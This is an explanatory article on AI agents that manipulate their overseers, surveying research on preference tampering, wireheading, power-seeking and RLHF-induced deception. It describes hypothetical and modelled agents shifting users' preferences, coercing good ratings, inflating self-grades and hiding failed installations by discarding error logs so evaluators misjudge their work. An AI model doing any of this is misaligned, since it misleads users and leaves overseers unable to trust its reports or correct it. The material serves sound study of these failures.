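# AI agents that manipulate the preferences and judgments of their overseers

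## Agents whose goal is set by a person

Instead of specifying a task in advance, designers of some AI agents have the agent pursue a person's wishes, approval or satisfaction and work out what that requires. They do this because nobody knows how to write down everything a person cares about. But people change their minds, and an agent that talks with someone all day can contribute to those changes. The agent may therefore score better by changing the person than by serving them. AI safety researchers discuss this problem using the terms manipulation, influence and feedback tampering. It affects both theoretical designs and the chatbots people use now.

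*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. It is already unclear which instruction the assistant should follow, and its training makes the problem worse. The developers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore drops her original request, soothes her worries and goes along with a routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up content and sincerely endorses what the assistant did to her, though she might have found the result horrifying when she gave the first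 instruction.

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that most of this work draws on, the objective is *reward*, a number that the agent receives at each step and acts to maximize over time. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In a real system, the reward function is typically a computer program that takes input from sensors, and there is sometimes a channel through which a user can correct it.

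Nobody has a formula for a good conversation comparable to diamonds minus rocks, so chatbot developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare the model's answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and those predictions serve as the reward. Training therefore increases an estimate of what a person would say after looking at the answer. The *overseer* is the person whose wishes, approval or feedback defines what the agent should do. Alice is her assistant's overseer, and in RLHF the overseers are the people who compare answers.

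An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else. Everitt and colleagues define it causally: an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. This definition doesn't require malice or a plan that the agent could describe. Changing Alice's mind is an instrumental goal for the assistant because it can do so and doing so raises its reward. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already do something similar, shifting users' emotional state so that they give more likes.

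### The same request under three designs

Alice's assistant is a *preference-satisfying agent*, meaning its objective is to maximize how well her preferences are met. If she wants salads and gets burgers, it scores badly. It can raise its score by getting her salads or by making her prefer burgers, and an objective that counts only her satisfaction at the end doesn't distinguish between the two. In Carroll and colleagues' story, changing her preference happens to be more effective.

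An *assistance game* gives the agent a different relation to her wishes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it up as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which comes from the human's own reward function, but only the human knows what that function is. The robot has to learn it while acting, by watching, asking and trying things. (It is not meant to take over the human's tastes. A robot that sees someone stumble toward the kitchen in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, and should not end up wanting coffee itself.)

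An agent playing this game with Alice treats her two instructions as evidence of what she values. The request for fast food might show that she cares about pleasure more than her first instruction suggested, or it might equally be the lapse she was trying to guard against. An agent that is unsure which is true has a reason to ask her before it orders anything. In the model, it also gains nothing by talking her out of her worries, because its reward depends on what she values and none of its actions can change that. This protection depends on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumption that the human's reward parameters are static, and Alice's case is difficult because hers are not.

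The third design has no long-range goal. At each step, an *approval-directed agent* takes the action its overseer would rate highest on reflection. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he considered it at length, for instance for a few hours. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate any actions, because Arthur only predicts his ratings.

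If Alice takes Hugh's place, the approval-directed assistant could order the burger, refuse, remind her of what she asked for, or quietly try to make her stop worrying. It considers how Alice would rate each action itself after thinking it over, and she would probably rate the attempt to stop her worrying poorly. A preference-satisfying agent looks for actions that will leave Alice content six months from now, whereas the approval-directed agent relies on Alice to consider the consequences. If she thinks refusing will have better consequences than ordering, she should rate refusing higher, and the agent follows her rating.

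Even this short description shows two gaps. First, Christiano points out that Hugh may rate an action highly because he does not understand it, so an agent that simply maximized his ratings could get approval he would not give if he understood the action. Second, "Alice, having thought it over" could mean the Alice who gave the original instruction or the Alice who has already had months of soothing.

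### Wants, beliefs and verdicts

In all three designs, the agent learns what to do from Alice, either directly or by predicting her. It can interfere with this source at more than one point.

*Preference tampering* is when an agent changes what its overseer wants so that the agent scores better. The Alice case is the standard illustration, and the worry is still current. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a personalized assistant gradually moves a user's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while it appears to serve them. A system that has learned someone's values, biases and emotional weak points is well placed to do this. In preference laundering, the new preferences serve the system's own objectives, which may be commercial or political, whereas in the Alice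 case no burger chain is paying for the change, and a reward for satisfaction is enough to produce it.

The assistant can also change what Alice believes without changing what she wants. Suppose she still wants healthy meals, but the assistant keeps ordering from the same burger place and sends her a weekly summary that undercounts the salt, so she gives it five stars. This is *judgment tampering*, which means changing what the overseer believes about the agent's work so that she rates it higher even though it hasn't improved. RLHF is vulnerable to this because people give feedback on answers the model has already produced, based on how those answers strike them. Carroll and colleagues warn that, without special measures, such training may reward a model for winning people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

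The agent can also obtain a *forced verdict*, which is approval gained through pressure or threat while the overseer's wants and beliefs stay the same. Suppose the assistant also manages Alice's prescriptions and tells her that refills tend to go more smoothly for people who leave good reviews. She knows what she has been eating and minds it, but she gives five stars anyway. Carroll and colleagues list coercion, along with deceit and manipulation, among the means that a badly chosen objective might encourage.

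One way to tell these apart is by what would undo them. If Alice gave five stars because of the false summary, an accurate record of her meals would lead her to withdraw them. The record would not change her rating if she had stopped caring about her health, because she already knows what she eats. She would withdraw a forced rating without learning anything new about her meals, once the threat ended and she believed it had ended.

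"Soothing her health concerns" could mean that the assistant persuaded Alice, falsely, that her blood pressure is nothing to worry about, which would be a change in her beliefs. It could also mean that she now cares less about her future health, which would be a change in what she wants. Most real cases probably involve some of each. Carroll and colleagues' formal model of changing preferences groups preferences, beliefs and emotions together as a person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what the agent does. But they present Alice's story as a change in preferences, which makes the case harder to judge. If the assistant had merely lied to her, few people would hesitate to call it misaligned. If she has all the facts and is happy, the objection has to rest on something else, perhaps the authority of her earlier wishes or the way the change came about.

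Not every influence on a person is a fault. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may be that they change the people who use them. A rule against changing the user at all would forbid these agents too.

### Wireheading and power-seeking

Writers on AI safety already had two categories for agents that go wrong while pursuing reward, and both seem like they might apply to Alice's assistant.

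*Wireheading* means raising the reward signal by acting on whatever produces it instead of doing the task. The word goes back to experiments on rats. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of certain parts of their own brains. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a biographical memoir, reprints Olds's own account of the discovery, which was partly an accident because an electrode missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. The rat received a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to one corner of a box, and it kept going back there. By the second day the experimenters could steer it almost anywhere by rewarding each step in the right direction with a small shock.

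They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of each arm. They stimulated it halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, stopped there every time, and never reached the food. The first animal given a lever to stimulate itself did so about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, it pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

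In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) recorded rats pressing a lever up to 7,000 times an hour to stimulate the most responsive brain sites. He also had rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next lever. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to their feet for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal. According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of self-stimulation research, rats will choose the stimulation over food and water.

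Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, which exaggerates Olds's results a little. Those results depended a good deal on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes farther forward seemed to have had enough after a while. One of them, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for an hour a day, and the same number of times when it had the lever for 24 hours. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, the electrode behind the original discovery was probably also in or near the septal area, although nobody definitively verified its position.

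The relevant point for AI is that the signal stopped tracking what it normally tracks. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a special case of *reward hacking*, the exploitation of a badly specified reward function. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt is hacking its reward if it dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again. Its sensors and counter work as designed, but the designers measured the wrong thing. A wireheading robot would instead interfere with the counter.

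Africa and Ting produced a small version of this in two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models did a task, such as summarizing a news article in one sentence, and then graded their own work. When the grade served as the reward, the reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while measured accuracy was about 0.05. With an external score as the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, since models whose self-grades had no effect on their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade counted. Africa and Ting acknowledge that these are small models with a very simple way to cheat, so the result shows that the incentive can lead models to inflate their grades during training, but not how a larger model would respond to it.

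The other category is *power-seeking*, which means gaining or keeping the ability to bring about many different outcomes, beyond what the designers intended. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes it from ordinary malfunction using the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned but, as described, not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted people who tried to take away its control of the grid.

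The usual reason to expect such bids is that power is useful for nearly any purpose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental ones, and gives resources and information as examples of things that increase an agent's power to achieve its final goals, whatever they are. Thorstad (2026) disputes how far this supports the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he replies that an agent can find power useful and still refuse to do whatever it takes to get it, just as he could use more money but would not rob a bank to get it.

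Alice's assistant may be wireheading, with Alice in the role of the rat's electrode, or it may be seeking power over the one person placed to correct it. It may also be doing something that neither term was meant to describe. The classification matters in practice because it suggests a remedy. Africa and Ting's remedy for wireheading is an architecture in which the agent does not control, and cannot come to control, its reward signal. It is hard to say what that architecture would look like when the signal is Alice's opinion and the assistant's job is to talk to Alice.

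## Why maximizing satisfaction can reward changing the person

Researchers worried about social media feeds before they worried about assistants like Alice's. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers an algorithm that picks posts to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on a post. Russell argues, in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, that the algorithm does better by changing people's preferences until their clicks become more predictable than by showing them things they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The user's mind is part of the environment the algorithm acts on, and the algorithm learns which changes to that environment raise its reward.

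Russell also co-authored a more cautious version of the argument. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that recommenders trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. The *horizon* is the number of future steps over which an agent adds up reward when it plans or is trained. The claim is about which behavior earns the most reward, not about what Facebook or YouTube has done to anyone, and a small model is enough to check it.

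### A model in which preferences can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. A single reward function can't represent a person whose standards change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same problem with personalized assistants, which take a user's currently inferred preferences as their target.

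Carroll and colleagues extended the MDP in their 2024 paper to what they call a *Dynamic Reward MDP*, or DR-MDP:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, as before. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which scores the move from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ after the agent takes action $a_t$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ describes how both the world and the person change, so a single action can put a burger on Alice's table and make her care a little less about salt.

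The scores are meant to be whatever a good reward-learning method would produce when applied to the person in that cognitive state, for instance by asking them to rate every possible event. The person can also rate events that would happen while they were in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice today can give a low score to eating burgers next year, even if she would enjoy them then.

A designer now has to decide whose ratings to add up. The *real-time objective* scores each step by the person as they are at that step:

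$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon. This seems reasonable, since the person living through a moment is the one who judges it. Recommenders built with reinforcement learning use something close to it already. Their reward is usually a click or some other sign of engagement, and the click comes from the user in their current state of mind. (Carroll and colleagues compare seven other objectives, most of which take the ratings from some other version of the person.)

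Carroll and colleagues argue that even without the new formalism, someone would have to choose which of Alice's states of mind to use for scoring. One could treat her state of mind as one more fact about the world, like the contents of her fridge, and keep a single reward function that depends on it. If that function scores each step by her current state of mind, it is the real-time objective again. If it doesn't, the choice still has to be made.

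### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced, and starts in the natural one. Showing him conspiracy theories puts him in the influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to the natural one. Nothing else in the world changes.

Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at -100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state. The values for doing nothing, +10 in the natural state and -100 in the influenced one, come from an appendix example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

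Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy content at every step. The first exposure reaches natural Bob and scores -100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, so that exposure and every later one score +100. If the system leaves him alone, it scores +10 at each step. The totals for the two policies follow.

| Horizon (steps) | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
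| 1 | 10 | -100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Influence starts to pay at the third step. The first exposure costs 110 points compared with doing nothing, and each later one gains 90, so one later exposure is too few to recover the loss and two are enough. Mixed policies do worse at these horizons. Delaying the conversion leaves less time to profit from it, and stopping afterwards costs 100 points, because influenced Bob resents being left alone. From three steps on, the best policy under the real-time objective is to convert Bob immediately and keep going. (One appendix table lists Bob's case as influence that pays at every horizon, which contradicts both the main text and these totals.)

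This is preference tampering, even though the reporting is honest and the sensors work. Every number in the sum is a correct record of how Bob rated that step at the time.

An agent can change a person's preferences without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a robot and a human make onion soup. The human cares about the score but also prefers some jobs to others, and comes to like whichever job they do. Each soup takes three onions and only one plate, so a person who likes delivering onions gets to do their preferred job more often than one who likes delivering plates. If the human starts out liking only plates, a robot with the real-time objective has an incentive to stand in front of the plates until the human gives up and starts carrying onions.

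### Influence compared with what?

To say that the system influenced Bob, one needs some idea of how he would have turned out without it. Carroll and colleagues assume an *inaction policy*, written $\pi_{noop}$, under which the agent does nothing at every step. The sequence of cognitive states that the person then goes through is their natural evolution, which can include plenty of change. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it gives a different probability distribution over those sequences:

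$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{noop})$$

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal under it, not just some of them, changes how the person would naturally evolve.

The definition of an influence incentive is broader than the causal one that Everitt and colleagues use for instrumental goals, because it includes changes to people that are side effects of no use to the agent. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only objective is to behave as randomly as possible. Its random behavior may change the people around it. The change doesn't raise the agent's score, but the agent still has an influence incentive because every optimal policy causes the change.

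The definition's weak point is the inaction policy, because a feed has to show something and it isn't obvious which selection of posts amounts to doing nothing. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, reasoning that a recommender based on upvotes would probably serve it, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The definition also ignores the size of a change, so a slight change of taste counts as much as Bob's conversion. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) keeps the comparison with a baseline but measures the distance between the preferences expected under the agent's policy and those expected under the baseline. It then caps both the total distance over the horizon and the shift allowed in any single step. Someone still has to choose the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* notes that this choice depends on cultural and developmental context.

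### Why a long enough horizon makes influence pay

Bob's numbers are made up, so the example may not generalize. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases. In these cases, the world has finitely many states, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the person has two cognitive states, an initial one $\theta_0$ and an influenced one $\theta_\Delta$. The person enters $\theta_\Delta$ only if the agent takes a particular influence action in some state it can reach, and cannot return to $\theta_0$ afterward.

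Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns over an endless run starting from world state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the starting state of the world, $s'_\Delta$ its state just after the influence action, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never influence the person. The theorem states that if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

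for some positive $\epsilon$, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In other words, if the agent can keep the changed person happier on average than it could ever keep the unchanged person, an agent that looks far enough ahead will do best by changing them.

The proof formalizes the arithmetic of Bob's table. Getting the person into the new state takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. Afterwards, the agent gets more than $\epsilon$ in extra reward per step, on average, compared with anything it could have earned by leaving the person alone. The total gain grows with the horizon, so over a long enough horizon it exceeds the loss.

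The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because doing nothing cures him, but the same reasoning applies. Even a strong objection gives him little protection. If natural Bob rated the first exposure at -10,000, a hundred times worse than before, converting him would still score higher than leaving him alone for any horizon of at least 113 steps.

A defender of the real-time objective could reply that a rating of -10,000 is still not low enough. If Bob dreads spending the rest of his life as a conspiracy theorist, he should rate the first exposure lower the longer that life is, and a penalty that grew fast enough with the horizon would remove the incentive to change him. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Natural Bob would set his rating to outweigh influenced Bob's, influenced Bob could raise his own in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. I think this comparison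 is only partly convincing, since Bob can sincerely find more years as a conspiracy theorist worse without trying to win a vote. However, the agent would have to learn that rating from Bob's feedback, and a click or a thumbs-down on one post doesn't show how his rating depends on the horizon.

### Why a short horizon is not a cure

The theorem might suggest keeping horizons short, and this does prevent some kinds of influence. An agent that trains on single conversations cannot practice a manipulation that takes ten of them. Influence that lowers reward at first, as in Bob's case, isn't worthwhile for the agent if its horizon ends before the gains arrive. But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does later.

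Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender that can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher reward immediately, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers the rewards they give afterwards. In a long interaction, a recommender that maximizes only the next reward at each step will show clickbait to any user who still trusts it. A recommender that plans further ahead accounts for the later losses and shows news instead. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

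The one-step recommender does worse when the user becomes disillusioned. Its influence on the user is a side effect of optimizing for the click, which is why it matters that the definition is broad. Bob's system, by contrast, benefits from the change in him.

In a worked example in the appendix, influence becomes possible as the horizon grows, then scores higher than leaving the person alone, then scores lower again. The agent commits at the start either to leaving the person alone, for 1 point per step, or to influencing them. Influence scores -10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third, and one point less on each step after that. With a horizon of one, the agent cannot change the person. From two to five steps it can, but influence scores lower. At six steps influence is ahead by 10 points to 6, and it stays ahead through fifteen. At sixteen it is behind, 15 to 16, because the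 later rewards are negative. A developer who shortened this agent's horizon from twenty steps to ten to make it safer would therefore give it an incentive to influence the person.

Real systems can influence people in many ways at once, and each may increase reward over a different range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait, which lets it learn how to make users addicted.

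It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. That prediction included what the user would watch afterwards, even though the system looks like a one-step planner because it picked one video at a time without working out a sequence. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the resulting data leads to the same policy as full long-horizon reinforcement learning.

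### Two Bobs and no common best policy

The totals so far show which policy scores best under the real-time objective, but not whether converting Bob is bad. Over three steps, natural Bob would give 30 points to a system that always leaves him alone and -300 to one that always shows him conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob would give the first system -300 and the second 300. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have, as is clearly the case with Bob.

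The real-time total of 100 for converting Bob mixes the two scales. Natural Bob gives the first rating, but the agent's first action converts him, so influenced Bob gives the other two.

Most people will want to throw out influenced Bob's ratings because the system manufactured them. The appendix example that supplied the values for doing nothing makes this harder to justify. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at -100. After exercising, she has more energy and rates nudges at +100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want them. Many people would side with influenced Diana, although others would call the trainer paternalistic. The numbers and transitions are all the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on the mathematics must treat the two cases alike. A designer who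 wants to protect Bob and nudge Diana needs information that the model leaves out.

The real-time objective can go wrong even when the person's original and influenced selves agree on what the agent should do. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person in their original state rates the agent doing nothing at 5 and influencing them at 0. In the influenced state, they rate the same actions at 25 and 20. Both versions of the person would rather the agent did nothing. Yet over two steps, doing nothing throughout scores 10, while influencing the person first and then doing nothing scores 25. The agent influences them because they rate both actions higher in the influenced state.

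The agent may have done the person a favor if the influence really leaves them 20 points better off whatever happens, but this requires the 25 and the 5 to measure the same thing on the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense between one person's earlier and later selves. Carroll and colleagues would leave the judgment to the person, whose two versions agree here. That seems right for an assistant, which has no better evidence about the common scale than the ratings themselves.

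### How easily people change

The example assumes that one exposure is certain to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but real people are harder to convert. The Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes Russell makes this objection. It accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change people, but argues that current ones probably don't. Making someone more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be small compared with the noise in the data and with the gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

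Making Bob more stubborn only delays the result. Suppose each exposure had only a 1 percent chance of converting him, and he then stayed converted as long as he kept seeing the content. With the same ratings, showing him conspiracy theories at every step would still score higher than doing nothing once the horizon reached about 190 steps. Someone who uses a feed daily quickly sees that many posts.

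But this calculation only shows which policy is best, and the objection is mainly about whether a system could learn it. To find the policy, the system would have to go through a long run of bad ratings and then connect a rare improvement with something it did a hundred steps earlier, using data from people who also change for reasons unrelated to the system. The theorem doesn't show whether training would get that far. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the agent knows how the person's cognitive state changes, and they call it an open empirical question whether deployed recommenders discover harmful long-term influence.

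The post also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them something new. A recommender that introduces someone to a YouTube channel may make their later clicks easier to predict without changing their tastes. This is a fair criticism of how loosely people use the argument, and it also applies to the DR-MDP, since a cognitive state can include beliefs. Bob's conversion looks at least as much like a change in what he believes as in what he wants. Carroll and colleagues agree that a mere change of belief shouldn't normally count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt that existing methods can separate the two from a person's feedback alone.

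Evidence from social media doesn't settle the matter. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe the evidence for all three popular concepts in their title as mixed, and complain that almost every paper seems to define them differently. This evidence is a poor basis for Russell's claims about fascism and the end of NATO, but it is too muddled to rule out smaller effects. A commenter on the forum post points out that Facebook has at least experimented with deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. The method suggests some planning beyond the next step, which the argument requires, but the commenter concedes that Facebook's paper doesn't analyze the experiments in enough detail to show whether that planning made a difference.

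## Misleading the person who judges

Bob's ratings all accurately reflected what he wanted at the time. But an agent can also win undeserved approval from an overseer whose wants never change, if she can't see everything it does. This is called judgment tampering, and Alice's false salt summary is an example.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues study a version of this problem with no person in it. The reward depends on an observation, such as a camera image, and not directly on the world:

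$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how observations relate to the facts that matter for the task. Some changes in this relationship are harmless, such as those that occur whenever a robot turns its head. *Input tampering* means pushing the relationship outside the range the designers intended. A self-driving car would be tampering if it found a bug in its GPS receiver that made it appear to have arrived, and then stopped driving.

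Their example returns to the grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent now sees only four tiles, to its upper right, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view. The fakes follow the agent around, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures taped to the camera lens. Adding a fifth fake clears them all, so the plan with the highest reward is to collect four and walk to the goal area, without having to move the real diamond. The reward function works as written, because it correctly counts the diamonds in the agent's view.

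The general form of this trick is the *delusion box*, which Ring and Orseau define in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* as any mechanism that lets an agent modify its own inputs. They argue that a reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be that confidence, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward the agent expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least $P$, because the agent can program it to show a reward of 1 forever. Leaving it alone gives at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would receive the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$. An agent that expects 0.5 without using the box will use it when it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it at about 91 percent.

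Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs would use the box too. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not rely on the box, because it wants observations it can't predict and learns nothing from ones it wrote itself. They don't give full proofs of these results. They also consider the reinforcement-learning agent after it has secured a constant reward of 1. If the environment can rewrite the agent's code, and it still receives accurate information alongside the fake reward, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive.

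But an agent that fakes its view by taping pictures over its lens can't see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that this discourages tampering only when the agent and the reward function share the same observations. A human judge doesn't share the agent's observations, so the agent can falsify what she sees and still see accurately itself.

### Replacing the camera with a person

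Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation. The overseer here is an evaluator who compares whole runs. The agent sees the full state of the world at every step, and she sees only observations. Her reward function is fixed. The *return* of a run, $G(\vec s)$, is the total reward that she would assign to the sequence of states $\vec s$ if she knew it. Since she doesn't, she forms a belief $B$ about which sequences could have produced what she saw, and judges the run by its expected return under that belief:

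$$G_{obs}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec O(\vec s))}\left[G(\vec s')\right]$$

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats $G_{obs}$ as $G$. Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always produces the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, training favors the policy with the highest expected $G_{obs}$, which they call $J_{obs}$. They call the true expected return $J$.

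The difference between $G_{obs}$ and $G$ can go either way. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates a policy's runs, and $\bar E^-$ the average amount by which she underrates them, counting zero for any run where the error goes the other way. Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{obs}$.
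- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$.

Overjustification is a failure even though it makes the evaluator's beliefs more accurate. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor is better informed but the project suffers.

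Their main theorem covers cases where no policy both looks best and is truly best. The policy that training selects must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. This follows from the definitions, which give $J_{obs} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ for any policy. Here $J_{obs}$ is how good the policy looks, $J$ is how good it is, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ are the average amounts of overrating and underrating. The selected policy has a higher $J_{obs}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so it must have more overrating, less underrating or both.

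### Hiding a failed installation

In the example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add to its command an instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation another 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more, because the evaluator would mind. Suppose attempts succeed half the time. When only the driver appears in the log, she thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there, for a return of 1, or to have hidden a failure, for a return of -5. She therefore values that log at -2.

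| After installing the driver, the agent | True expected return | Expected return as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | -2 |
| tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors. It is half a point worse than honest logging and looks a full point better.

This evaluator is suspicious enough to give even odds that a silent log conceals a failure. Hiding a failure works because she still rates a silent log above a visible failure, which is certain to score -4. Honest logging would score better only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

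The agent also doesn't need a concept of what the overseer believes. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A policy can meet this definition because training rewarded silent logs. Some other accounts of deception also require intent.

### Paying to prove success

In the overjustification example, the agent has installed Python and should now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging prints only errors, so a successful installation and no attempt produce the same log. The agent can turn on verbose logging, which prints a long confirmation that the evaluator would rather not read. Counting from after Python is installed, success is worth 5, failure is worth −1, and verbose output subtracts 1 when the installation succeeds. Attempts again succeed half the time. "Trust" in the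 table is the probability the evaluator assigns to a successful installation when the log is empty.

| After installing Python, the agent | True expected return | As it looks with 10% trust | As it looks with 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| installs NumPy with normal logging | 2 | -0.25 | 1.75 |
| installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With little trust, the agent gives up half a point of real value to prove that it did the work. With a lot of trust, it does nothing and lets her assume that the installation went well. This is deceptive inflation, even though no message is false or deleted. No level of trust leads the agent to choose normal logging, the best policy, because normal logging at best produces the same silent log as doing nothing and risks a visible error.

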